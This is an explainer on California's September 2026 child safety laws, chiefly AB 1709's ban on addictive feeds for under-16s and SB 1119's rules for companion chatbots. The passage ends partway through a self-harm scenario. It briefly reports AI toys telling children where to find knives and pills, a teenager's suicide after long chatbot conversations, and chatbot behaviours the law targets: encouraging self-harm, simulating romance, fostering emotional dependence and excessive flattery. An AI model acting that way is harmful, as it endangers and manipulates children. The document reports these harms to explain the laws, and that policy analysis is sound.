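# Are California's September 2026 child safety laws the strictest US state rules on AI and social media?

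## What did California sign in September 2026, and who called it the strictest?

On 10 September 2026 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed 13 bills on children's use of social media, artificial intelligence (AI) and related technology. Two drew most of the attention. AB 1709 bars social media companies from giving users under 16 "addictive features", chiefly video that plays automatically and feeds personalized with users' data. SB 1119 regulates companion chatbots, AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. Lawmakers, campaigners and some of the press described the package, or parts of it, as the strictest or strongest in the United States. The lawmakers who wrote the bills hope to set standards for other states, according to California Courts' *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026).

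Newsom held the ceremony at a children's museum in Sausalito. Maria Raine brought a photograph of her son Adam, who died by suicide in 2025, aged 16. SB 1119 is named Adam's Law after him. His parents said he had isolated himself and talked for months with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, according to The American Bazaar's *California Gov. Newsom signs 13 laws targeting social media, AI risks* (2026). Wiener (2026), in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*, described other worries behind the bills. AI plush toys had told children how to light matches and where to find knives and pills. In a recent survey, nearly a third of teenagers rated talking with an AI companion at least as satisfying as talking with friends. Newsom, who has four children, said parents could not compete with the engineering or the algorithms.

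A few weeks earlier, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had settled a lawsuit in which California and 28 other states accused it of deliberately designing features to addict children. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026), an Associated Press report; the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters put the figure at up to $17 billion. Meta will also limit "likes" on underage users' accounts and stop sending them notifications during school hours. It still objected to AB 1709, arguing that it also uses personalisation to give teenagers content suited to their age.

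### The 13 laws

Press reports and a law firm's summary give bill numbers for five of the laws. The table lists the other eight by subject, mostly following Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026), which took its list from the governor's office. "AB" bills began in the State Assembly and "SB" bills in the State Senate. The names in brackets are legislators who wrote the bills.

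| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| AB 1709 (Lowenthal) | Bars addictive features for social media users under 16 |
| SB 1119, Adam's Law (Padilla, Bauer-Kahan, Wicks) | Requires time limits, parental controls, crisis protocols and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use |
| AB 2 (Lowenthal) | Makes large social media companies liable for damages when their lack of ordinary care injures a child |
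| SB 867 (Padilla) | Stops the making and sale of toys with companion chatbots for children under 16, for four years |
| AB 2246 | Replaces the state's 2022 design code, a law on how companies build online products that children are likely to use |
| Age assurance | Expands and revises the duty to check users' ages |
| Child sexual abuse material | Extends existing protections to digitally altered and AI-generated material, and widens companies' duty to act on abuse content |
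| School-issued devices, student data, digital wellness | Three further subjects that the governor's office named |

Xinhua listed five subjects for the eight laws, so either some subjects cover more than one law or the list, which it introduced with "including", is incomplete. The age assurance law is probably AB 1856, which was before a Senate committee in July 2026. The legal tracker ungovr said then that the bill would extend age signals to browsers and websites. Age signals are the age brackets that a phone's operating system passes to apps.

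AB 2246, the design code, is very likely one of the 13 bills, though some accounts leave this unclear. CalMatters mentioned a new law on products "likely to be accessed by children" directly after two bills that Newsom had signed earlier in the week. But MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) reported that the Kids Code Coalition, a campaign group, applauded the governor for signing the design code on the day of the ceremony. Xinhua's list of subjects, taken from the governor's office, also includes children's privacy. MLex's summary is confusing, however, because it describes the contents of AB 1709 under the design code's name.

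Newsom signed two other bills earlier in the week, on Wednesday 9 September. They require the state to write rules for independent organisations that evaluate the safety of AI models, and to keep a register of AI auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audit. These bills concern AI companies in general and children only incidentally.

### How a bill becomes law, and who enforces it

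Both houses of the California legislature must pass a bill in the same form before it goes to the governor. The 2026 session ended on 31 August, and Governor Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bills sent to him. A bill that the governor neither signs nor vetoes by the deadline becomes law anyway, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto. Newsom's signature was not guaranteed. In 2024 he vetoed about 18% of the nearly 1,000 bills that legislators passed in the final days of the session, according to CalMatters (2025). In this case he signed in front of cameras, 20 days before the deadline.

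After the governor signs a bill, the Secretary of State files it and gives it a chapter number in that year's statutes. AB 1709 is chapter 183 of 2026 and SB 1119 is chapter 190.

AB 1709 starts on 1 January 2027, the default date for ordinary bills from the 2026 session. The other 12 laws start then too, except where their text sets a different date or postpones a particular duty.

No single agency enforces the package. The state's Attorney General, an elected official who heads California's Department of Justice and can take companies to court on the public's behalf, handles much of the enforcement. AB 1709 also lets the Attorney General write regulations, which can fill in or extend what the statute covers, and sets up an e-Safety Advisory Commission inside the department. Under AB 2246, only the Attorney General or another public prosecutor may bring a case. AB 2 instead provides damages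 for an injured child. How strongly the package is enforced will therefore depend partly on the Attorney General's budget and priorities, and partly on families and their lawyers.

### What California had done before

The package revises and adds to four years of earlier law. In 2022 Newsom signed AB 2273, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which his office announced in *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children’s Online Data and Privacy* (2022). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later found part of it unconstitutional. SB 976, from 2024, prohibits platforms from knowingly giving a minor an addictive feed without a parent's consent. On 13 October 2025, Newsom signed several child safety bills, including SB 243 on companion chatbots and AB 1043 on age signals. He vetoed AB 1064, a tougher chatbot bill, hours after signing SB 243.

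AB 56, another of the October 2025 laws, requires warning labels on social media. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it, and Attorney General Rob Bonta and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored it, which in California means that they proposed the bill or campaigned for it from outside the legislature. Platforms must show users under 18 a notice citing the US Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesperson on public health. It states that social media may benefit some young people but is linked to serious harm to mental health and has not been proved safe for them. The notice appears when a user first opens the app, after three hours of use, and again after that, according to JURIST's *California governor signs law requiring social media to put health warning labels*. AB 56 and AB 1709 both start on 1 January 2027. AB 1709 goes further by removing the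 feed for users under 16, while AB 56 lets teenagers keep scrolling after they see the label.

Dinzeo (2026), in *California passes slate of bills advancing child online-safety push*, interprets this history as a push entering "a more mature phase", in which legislators apply what they learned from years of litigation. AB 2246 fits that interpretation because it drops the data protection impact assessments, written reviews of a product's risks to children, that the Ninth Circuit had found unconstitutional. The package has a reputation for being strict, but it retreats on this point, which is a reason not to assume that each new California law is stricter than the last.

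### Where "strictest" comes from

Life.ru, a Russian news outlet, called the new California rules the "strictest". The New York Times more carefully called them "some of the strongest", which would still be true if another state, such as Utah or Nebraska, had gone further.

In the United States, the boldest claims were mainly about one law, SB 1119, and came from the people who wrote it or worked alongside them. In April 2026, when SB 1119 and a related bill, AB 2023, were still in committee, the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks issued a press release titled *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (2026). Legislators sometimes change bills after that stage, so the title described a text that was not yet final.

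After the final vote, Bauer-Kahan, Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla, who authored the legislation, changed the adjective to "the most comprehensive" when they described its digital protections for children who interact with chatbots in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Both releases based their claims on breadth, presenting the legislation as a comprehensive regulatory framework. That claim is fair for SB 1119, which covers age, time limits, advertising, crisis response and audits in a single statute. But a broader law is not necessarily stricter, since a state that simply banned companion chatbots for minors would have a much shorter and stricter law.

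By the time of the signing, state officials were now calling SB 1119 the country's strictest regulatory framework for AI companion chatbots, The American Bazaar reported. In retelling, this claim about one chatbot law could easily have become a claim about California's rules for children online in general, but there is no evidence that Life.ru got its claim this way.

Newsom's own claim was oddly modest. He said that California would again lead the nation but that "the bar is pretty damn low", and blamed Congress and the president for failing to act. Earlier California laws were also promoted as first or leading. The 2022 design code was called "first-in-nation", and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025) described the October 2025 bills as "maintaining the state's position as a national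 leader". Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) called the labels in AB 56, which the group had sponsored, "first-of-their-kind". Being first is easier to check than being strictest, and easier to lose, since other states can copy a law and then tighten it.

California's October 2025 package included an app store law that was less restrictive than those of at least three other states, although California described itself as a national leader. The law, AB 1043, requires operating system providers and app stores to ask users their ages when they create an account, and to tell app developers which of four age brackets each user falls into. It does not require a parent's permission for a download. MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law* pointed out at the time that Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed more restrictive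 laws, which require app stores to verify ages and block minors from downloading apps without parental approval. Google and Meta had both supported the California bill.

The reactions of companies and critics in September 2026 are weak evidence of whether the laws are the strictest, but they come from people with no reason to flatter the governor. OpenAI supported SB 1119 and said that it "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". Support from a company the law regulates is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't disprove it, because the company may have faced a worse alternative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, urged Newsom to veto AB 1709 as "well-intentioned, but deeply flawed" and argued that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media. Of all the descriptions of the package, the EFF's criticism comes closest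 to a specific argument that one of the laws is severe.

### Six tests of strictness

Nobody who called the laws the strictest explained what would make one law stricter than another. The six questions below are a way to compare strictness, and they apply equally to laws on social media and on chatbots. A state can rank first on one question and far behind on another, and there is no natural way to weight them.

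1. Which ages does the law cover? AB 1709 and the toy moratorium protect children under 16. SB 1119 and AB 56 cover everyone under 18. A higher limit reaches more people, but a warning label for 17-year-olds is a lighter thing than a ban for 15-year-olds, so the age means little apart from what the law forbids.

2. Does it ban accounts, ban features or impose duties? An account ban keeps the child off the service. A feature ban lets the child stay and use a plainer version of it. A duty, such as the ordinary care that AB 2 demands, leaves the design to the company and attaches consequences if things go wrong. AB 1709 is on paper a feature ban with a choice built in: a company can drop the features for users under 16 or keep those users off altogether. The EFF's argument is that the law defines the features so broadly that companies have no real choice. If that is right, AB 1709 belongs with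 the account bans.

3. Can a parent lift the limit? SB 976 let parents consent to an addictive feed; AB 1709 removes that option for users under 16. SB 1119 goes the other way. By default it holds children to one hour of continuous chatbot use and two hours a day, but parents can adjust the settings. Parental consent also cuts both ways as a measure. It loosens a rule that would otherwise be a ban, and it tightens one that would otherwise let a child download any app.

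4. How does the company establish age? The methods run from asking for a date of birth to inspecting an identity document. A ban with a weak check is easy for a child to get round. A strong check falls on adults as well, since a company cannot find the children among its users without checking everybody. SB 1119 gives chatbot companies a way out: they must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone, as Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explained. Accounts of AB 1709 differ on just this point. Xinhua reported that platforms must "verify" ages before providing the features, while Technology Law's summary has them taking "reasonable measures", which could be a good deal less.

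5. What are the penalties, and who can sue? A large fine that only one public office can seek may worry a company less than a smaller sum that any injured family can claim. Lawyers call the second arrangement a private right of action. The number of possible plaintiffs matters as much as the figure in the statute, and press reports usually give only the figure.

6. Is the law in force? Governors sign child safety laws that courts then stop, often through a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while a lawsuit goes on. California's design code went from "first-in-nation" in 2022 to repeal and replacement in 2026, with a court defeat in between. AB 1709 does not start until 1 January 2027, and lawsuits could stop it before then. Until it starts, a milder law that companies already have to obey does more to restrict them.

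## What must social media companies stop giving users under 16?

From 1 January 2027, AB 1709 bars covered platforms from providing an "addictive feature" to anyone under 16. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), lists addictive feeds and autoplay, and the Attorney General can add others by regulation.

The law does not prohibit endless scrolling or notifications, although some press reports listed more features than it covers. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), for example, said it prohibited endless scrolling. The mistake is understandable because the bill's definition included notifications, "endless scrolls" and their "functional equivalents" until the summer. The marked-up text in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 30 June, strikes them out. The signed law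 mentions them only in its opening findings, which explain why legislators acted and impose no duties. A company may therefore offer a 14-year-old endless scrolling, as long as the feed isn't an addictive one. The Attorney General could add either feature back to the definition by regulation, but has no duty or deadline to do so.

The definition describes the banned features as "psychologically exploitative", intended to maximize engagement and foreseeably leading to compulsive use. This wording could cause disputes later because it can be read in two ways. It may simply be the legislature's judgment about all personalised feeds and all autoplay, or it may require prosecutors to prove that the description fits the particular feed in each case. A company accused of breaking the law would presumably argue for the second reading.

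### What counts as an addictive feed

The definition of an addictive feed comes almost word for word from SB 976, the 2024 law on parental consent. It covers a site or app, or part of one, that shows several pieces of media made or shared by users and recommends, selects or prioritises them based even "in part" on information about the viewer or their device. A list that is the same for everyone, such as the day's most-watched videos, is not covered.

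Seven exceptions allow certain kinds of information and media, alone or in combination. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the statute.

| Exception | What it would allow on a video app |
|---|---|
| 1. Information that the app does not persistently associate with the user or device, and that does not concern the user's past interactions with media | Videos popular in the user's area, if the app uses the location once and forgets it |
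| 2. Search terms that the app does not persistently associate with the user or device | Results for "bicycle repair", if the search has no effect on tomorrow's home page |
| 3. Privacy and accessibility settings, technical information about the device, and signals about whether the user is a minor | Videos in a format that the user's phone can play |
| 4. Specific media, or a particular creator's media, that the user expressly asked for, without ranking by other personal information and without autoplay | The newest videos from channels the user follows |
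| 5. Direct, private communications | A clip that a friend sends |
| 6. The next item in an existing sequence from the same creator or source, without autoplay | Part 4 of a series after part 3, once the user taps it |
| 7. Selection that is necessary to comply with AB 1709 or its regulations | Any sorting that a future regulation demands |

When a 15-year-old in Fresno opens a short-video app in January 2027, the app can't show her a home page built from her two years of viewing or suggest videos based on those she liked or lingered over. She can still follow a hundred creators and watch their videos newest first. She can also search, comment, message her friends and post videos. The app may still recommend her videos to adults, since the law restricts only what she receives. But if the app reorders videos from the creators she follows by how long she is likely to watch each one, the permitted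 list becomes an addictive feed.

The term "autoplay" is harder to apply because AB 1709 does not define it, and on many short-video apps each clip starts as soon as the user swipes to it. A cautious company would show a still image and wait for a tap, while a bolder one would argue that the swipe was a request to play.

The law covers any website or app that offers an addictive feature as "a significant part" of its service, a phrase it also leaves undefined. It exempts services where users interact only through purchases or consumer reviews, and feeds whose main purpose is cloud storage. The June amendments would have limited the law to social media platforms and anything the Attorney General added, but the final text again covers other online services. Autoplay alone counts as an addictive feature, so a streaming service that automatically plays the next episode could arguably be covered.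 However, legislators' analyses of the bill focus on social media throughout, so a court might well read the law more narrowly.

### Accounts and age checks

Users under 16 may open or keep an account if the platform provides no addictive features with it. A platform that does not allow such accounts must delete its under-16 users' accounts and the associated personal information.

Before it provides an addictive feature to any user, a platform has to establish the user's age, in a fixed order:

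1. It uses the age signal from the phone's operating system or app store, under AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act.
2. If it cannot verify the user's age that way, it relies on the age determination that SB 976 requires.

The law also places a general duty on platforms to take "reasonable measures" to keep the features away from under-16s. Both that phrase and "verify" appear in the text, which is why some accounts of AB 1709 said platforms must verify ages and others said they must take reasonable measures. "Verify" is weaker than it sounds, because the signal relies on an age bracket that a parent can enter on the child's device without an identity document.

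The second step fits the law badly because the test in SB 976 is whether a user is under 18, while AB 1709 depends on whether they are under 16. If a 17-year-old logs in on an old laptop that sends no age signal, the platform may conclude only that it cannot show she is an adult, and it still won't know whether she is under 16. The Attorney General could fix this by regulation.

The rules for SB 976's own age checks are not yet final. The California Department of Justice's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), from May, would require companies to use methods whose accuracy they can test and measure, publish a report on those methods, and offer an appeal. A company that identified a user as a minor on its app would also have to treat that user as a minor on its website. The department put the average first-year cost of age checks at $82,707 for operators with the largest user bases, a trivial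 amount for a large platform. It must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), it was reviewing public comments after the comment period closed on 30 June, and a separate state office then gets 30 working days to check the rules. If the rules are late, companies will have little guidance beyond the statute's phrase "reasonably determined".

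Earlier versions of AB 1709 also barred platforms from using age-check data for advertising, profiling or recommendations, but the final text omits that section. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001* shows that SB 976 limits how companies can use the information they collect for its age checks, so data collected through the fallback method still has some protection.

### The penalties

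A platform faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per affected minor if it breaks the law negligently, and up to $50,000 if it breaks it knowingly.

If a platform negligently showed personalised feeds to 10,000 Californians under 16, a court could order it to pay at most $25,000 per child, or $250 million. If it did so knowingly, the maximum would be $50,000 per child, or $500 million. At the higher rate, the maximum for 360,000 children would be $18 billion, which is also the most Meta agreed to pay in its settlement with the states.

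These are maximums, and actual penalties could be far lower. The court must consider the platform's size, how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and whether the platform tried in good faith to obey the law. The statute sets no penalty for a violation that is neither knowing nor negligent, so a company that checked ages carefully but was fooled by a 15-year-old should have a decent defence. Families cannot sue under AB 1709, because only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor can bring a case.

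### What applies to 16- and 17-year-olds

AB 1709 protects only users under 16. SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, requires parental consent for addictive feeds for everyone under 18, so it also covers 16- and 17-year-olds.

Until the end of 2026, that rule applies only if a company actually knows that the user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. From 1 January 2027, the company must have reasonably determined that the user is an adult or get a parent's consent. For a 17-year-old, this is the bigger change of the new year, and it comes from a law that Newsom signed in 2024.

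SB 976 also restricts notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m., and between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May, unless a parent consents. Companies must give parents controls over their child's use. By default, these block access from midnight to 6 a.m. and limit the addictive feed to one hour a day, according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27002*. Courts have blocked parts of the Act while a lawsuit continues, but not its central rule on feeds.

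| From 1 January 2027 | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Addictive feed | Banned, even if a parent agrees | Only with a parent's consent; one hour a day by default |
| Autoplay | Banned | Allowed outside addictive feeds; within them, only with a parent's consent |
| Notifications at night and in school hours | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |

A 17-year-old whose parents have not consented will therefore see much the same plain app as a 15-year-old, but only the 17-year-old's parents can change it by consenting. Under the draft rules, a company would need the minor's permission before it approached a parent.

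California had already restricted addictive feeds for under-16s, so AB 1709 is a smaller step than the headlines suggested. It removes parents' power to lift the restriction, extends the restriction to autoplay, and lets the Attorney General add other features.

A company can obey both the Act and SB 976, although the digital rights group EFF argued that they conflict. The two laws treat parental consent differently, but SB 976 allows a platform to provide the feed once a parent agrees and doesn't require it to. The Act's protections also apply in addition to those in other laws.

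### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 also creates a seven-member commission to advise the state on online safety. The governor appoints four members, and the leader of the Senate, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Attorney General appoint one each. The commission must include people with expertise in at least one of several fields, such as pediatrics, child psychology, platform design and education. At least one member must have worked on LGBTQ+ civil rights or on policy for LGBTQ+ youth. Members receive expenses but no pay.

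They can advise on how well age checks work, how age restrictions affect different groups of young people, which design features do harm, and what the Attorney General should put in regulations. They must report to the legislature and the governor by 1 January each year.

The commission cannot enforce anything. The final text calls it "purely advisory" and makes its recommendations nonbinding. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, originally wanted it to do more. *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, a question-and-answer page from his office, gave it the job of "implementing and enforcing" internet safety law. Earlier versions of the bill also required the Attorney General to write regulations in consultation with the commission, but senators removed that requirement in August. EFF attacked an earlier version of the commission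 as a "shadowy" body that would waste public money on enforcement. Its complaint about enforcement no longer applies, but its complaint about money might, since the Senate Appropriations Committee expected "significant to major costs" every year.

### From an account ban to a feature ban

Lowenthal introduced AB 1709 in February 2026 as a one-sentence statement of intent to set a minimum age for social media accounts. By spring it had become a full ban on accounts for under-16s on any platform where an addictive feed is a significant part of the service. It followed the model of Australia, which in December 2025 became the first country to bar under-16s from holding accounts on major platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) stressed that children could still look things up on social media without an account. The Assembly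 passed this version on 28 May by 76 votes to 0.

The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, opposed the ban, telling senators that online spaces can save the lives of those without support at home. ACLU California Action, a civil liberties group, also opposed it, arguing that young people would move to less regulated services. Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar, wrote in a newspaper column that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

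The most detailed alternative came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that had defended California's earlier social media laws in court. In a letter of 18 June, EPIC's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), it offered to support the bill if legislators banned the features instead of the accounts. Its main legal objection was that the ban restricted far more speech than its purpose required. As EPIC read the text, a platform that switched off addictive feeds for every child would still have to expel the children, so long as it kept the feeds for adults. (Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee had read the same text the other way, as leaving room for youth accounts without the feed.)

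EPIC also thought the ban would work badly. Companies could delete young users' accounts without changing their designs, and children who got round the ban would then be using the adult version, with no protections. On services that people can browse without an account, companies could still serve children personalised feeds by tracking their devices.

Twelve days later, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill after Lowenthal agreed to turn it into a ban on features. The committee's analysis attributed the change to "good faith stakeholder concerns" without naming any group. EPIC (2026) later described the change as the result of its work with lawmakers and youth safety advocates, which is plausible given the timing and content. On 1 July, Common Sense Media's *Statement on California Senate Judiciary Passage of AB 1709* (2026) still described a bill that barred children from accounts.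 The final version passed both houses on 31 August, 39–0 in the Senate and 78–0 in the Assembly.

EPIC did not get everything it asked for. It wanted addictive features off by default for users of all ages, and it wanted to end SB 976's parental-consent exception for everyone under 18, arguing that the exception makes parents enforce the state's rules. It had also warned that judges would probably treat a law that looked like a ban as a ban, and the drafting is careless about this. The new chapter is still titled "Covered Platform Age Restriction", and one of the findings still describes "a minimum age requirement for social media use" as reasonable and evidence-based, although the law no longer contains one. EPIC had proposed replacing that sentence, which anyone who challenges the law can now quote.

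### Is it still a ban?

In July, EFF argued that the amended bill defines addictive feeds so broadly that it covers "virtually every functional recommendation algorithm". Nearly every large social media service relies on such algorithms, so EFF thinks under-16s would lose those services as they currently exist. EFF also thinks a version without recommendations would be inadequate, because people rely on recommendations to find speech and to reach an audience for their own.

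The law's fourth exception allows a feed of accounts the user follows, provided that the platform does not rank it by other personal information or play the videos automatically. EFF was therefore wrong to give followed accounts as an example of information that would make a feed addictive. It is right about its other examples, likes and stated interests, because telling an app that you enjoy football is not a request for a specific video or creator.

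EFF also argued that the bill would push platforms to demand government IDs or face scans from everyone, because they would be liable whenever a child got past an age check. A later amendment weakened that objection. The June text required platforms to verify "the age of a user", while the final law requires the check only before a platform provides an addictive feature. If a platform offers a plain feed, adults who accept it don't have to prove their age. The penalties also depend on knowledge or negligence. Still, most adults will probably want to keep their current feed, and a company facing $25,000 per child in penalties may decide that a device signal isn't enough. EPIC is less worried about age checks than EFF is. In July, EPIC (2026) praised the draft SB 976 rules, which govern the fallback method, as protective of privacy and speech.

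Lowenthal's office said from the start that the bill would not cut children off from social media, because companies could redesign their products. That was doubtful under the earlier account ban, at least as EPIC read it, but the current text does let companies keep offering social media to children if they redesign it. Common Sense Media (2026), which co-sponsored the bill, said that companies must design their platforms for children's safety "or they cannot offer them to children".

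What happens to under-16s therefore depends on what companies choose to build. EPIC reported in its letter that platforms in Florida were deleting young users' accounts while keeping their addictive features. But Florida's law bans accounts for under-14s, so the deletions there are weak evidence of what companies will do in a state that allows the accounts. Meta agreed in its settlement to make changes similar to those in AB 1709, according to KALW, which suggests that Instagram will keep accounts for younger teenagers in some form.

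The answer may also differ by app. A service used mainly to message friends loses little without recommendations. On a short-video app, where most of what people watch comes from strangers, the plain version could be so dull that EFF's description would be fair. The company might decide that version isn't worth building, in which case AB 1709 would require it to delete the accounts of all its users under 16.

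## What must AI chatbots and talking toys do differently for children?

SB 1119, or Adam's Law, lets children in California keep using companion chatbots, but companies must work out which users are under 18, assess new chatbots for dangers to children, and limit how long children can talk to them. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from encouraging self-harm or feigning romance. Most of these requirements start on 1 July 2027, six months after the social media rules. SB 867 goes further and takes toys with companion chatbots off the market for four years.

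Legislators rewrote SB 1119 on 17 August 2026 and again on 28 August, three days before the final votes, so many descriptions of it are out of date. For example, *SB 1119* (2026), a page on the bill tracker GovBuddy, reproduces the final text, but its summary still mentions yearly risk assessments and a yearly public report by the Attorney General, both of which legislators had cut.

| Date | What starts or ends |
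|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Companies must determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child; the toy ban begins |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, default settings, limits on chatbots' behaviour, advertising and data rules |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for companies to test their safety controls with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a complaints system |
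| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first independent audits of chatbots already on the market |
| 1 January 2031 | The toy ban ends |
| 1 January 2032 | The audit duty extends to companies with revenue under $500 million |

These dates leave children with less protection in chatbot conversations for the first six months of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 243, the companion chatbot law of October 2025, requires companies to tell users they know are minors that the chatbot is AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. SB 1119 deletes those duties on 1 January 2027, but their replacements don't start until 1 July. This looks like a drafting oversight, since the repeal lacks the delayed start date that the new sections have. Throughout, companies must still have a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for users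 of all ages, and must tell them that a chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person could be misled.

### Does the law cover ChatGPT?

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers any AI system that converses in ordinary language, responds in a human-like way and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do rather than its intended purpose, so Eichen and Leong expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

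The law very probably covers ChatGPT. ChatGPT can recall earlier conversations, and legislators named the law after one of its users. In a letter to Newsom supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) also treated it as a measure that would affect how teenagers use ChatGPT.

The definition of a companion chatbot leaves out bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and smart speakers that don't sustain a relationship. SB 1119 also exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to staff. It has no matching exemption for schools, so a homework assistant that can also discuss a pupil's loneliness could count as a companion chatbot.

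### Age checks, and a way out

From 1 January 2027, a company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. As under AB 1709, it determines age first by the age signal and then by the test in SB 976, which it will often need when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser. The SB 976 test works better under SB 1119 than under AB 1709 because SB 976 and SB 1119 both set the cutoff at 18.

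Eichen and Leong noted that a user's own statement of age won't be enough under the Attorney General's draft rules for the SB 976 test. A company could estimate age from the user's face, inspect an identity document, or use a cryptographic method that reveals only whether the person is a minor.

Few general-purpose services are likely to treat everyone as a child, though that seems simpler, because it would limit adults to two hours a day until the company had actual knowledge that they were adults.

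A company that keeps under-18s out avoids nearly everything else in the law. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and doesn't allow users under 18, still has to determine users' ages and, from July 2027, publish a description of how it does so. Prosecutors can seek penalties if it fails. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, therefore overstated the exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of having to obey the bill. Other companies could also exclude minors, and a small one that earns little from teenagers may well decide that this is cheaper than complying.

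### Before a chatbot reaches children

SB 1119 does not give companies a general duty to keep chatbots safe for children. The 17 August draft required companies to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an "unreasonable risk of a covered harm" to a minor, but legislators deleted that duty 11 days later, according to the bill versions published by CalMatters (2026).

The law still uses the term "covered harm," which means any of four harms caused by a child's use of a chatbot: reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm, a highly offensive and unlawful intrusion on privacy, or unlawful discrimination.

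From 1 July 2027, a company that allows children to use its chatbots must assess these risks in writing before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must summarise the company's test results for each covered harm and explain its methods, including the public benchmarks and research it consulted and any outside experts who helped. If the company relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify doing so. The company must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

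The law sets no passing score, and no public body approves the chatbot before release. The public can read a safety policy on the company's website, but the policy only has to be "high-level".

A chatbot that is already on the market in July 2027 needs no assessment until its maker changes it materially, because the last amendments removed the deadline for existing products. This will matter little for large companies, which replace their models every few months, but a small companion app that rarely changes could go unassessed for years.

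### Settings, behaviour and advertising

A company that lets children use its chatbots must give them default settings that only a parent with a linked account can change. These settings turn off push notifications, stop the chatbot from carrying earlier conversations into new ones, and limit the child to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The daily limit covers all of one company's chatbots, so a child can still spend two hours a day with each of several companies' chatbots.

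Parents can adjust all of these settings. For children under 16, they must also be able to switch the chatbot off completely. The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. The chatbot may remember by default if the company has effective safeguards, for instance against returning to topics it has identified as risky. At every age, the chatbot may keep information it needs for the child's safety.

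The law then lists 14 kinds of behaviour that companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent when the user is a child.

| Area | What companies must try to prevent |
|---|---|
| Health and safety | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drinking, drug use, disordered eating or harm to others; trying to diagnose or treat the child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device; discouraging the child from taking a worry to a suitable adult |
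| Sex and romance | Engaging in obscene or sexual abuse material with the child; depicting the child or anyone else in it; expressing or simulating romantic interest |
| Emotional dependence | Claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion; claiming to understand the child through a special relationship; encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support; excessive flattery |
| Time, money and parents | Discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns; asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going; showing forbidden advertising; encouraging the child to evade parental controls or hide use |

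Companies and families will fight over what "reasonable measures" means. If a chatbot flatters a child, its maker hasn't broken the law as long as it made a reasonable effort to prevent that. Some permitted behavior is also hard to distinguish from what the law is meant to prevent. A chatbot that comforts a lonely 13-year-old well may also encourage her to keep coming back. The law expressly allows chatbots to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

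Companies may still advertise to children, within limits. They may not target advertisements using personal information from a child's conversations or data about the child's activity on other companies' sites. They may show labelled, age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, rough location or device, or on a product the child shows interest in during the current session. If a girl asks about running shoes, the company can show her an advertisement for them but can't add that interest to a profile of her.

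Companies may not sell the personal information that a chatbot gathers from children. They may use it only as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child asked for, keep users safe, or comply with the law. The section does not mention training AI models, so a company might argue that training on children's conversations helps to "maintain" the product, and a prosecutor might respond that it isn't necessary.

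### A conversation that turns to self-harm

Suppose that in October 2027 a 14-year-old boy in Bakersfield uses a chatbot app to talk about school and then about how he feels.

1. When he opens the app, his phone reports that he is between 13 and 15, so the company has to treat him as a child. The app displays a notice, in language suited to his age, that he is talking to an AI system. The notice returns periodically if the conversation is long.
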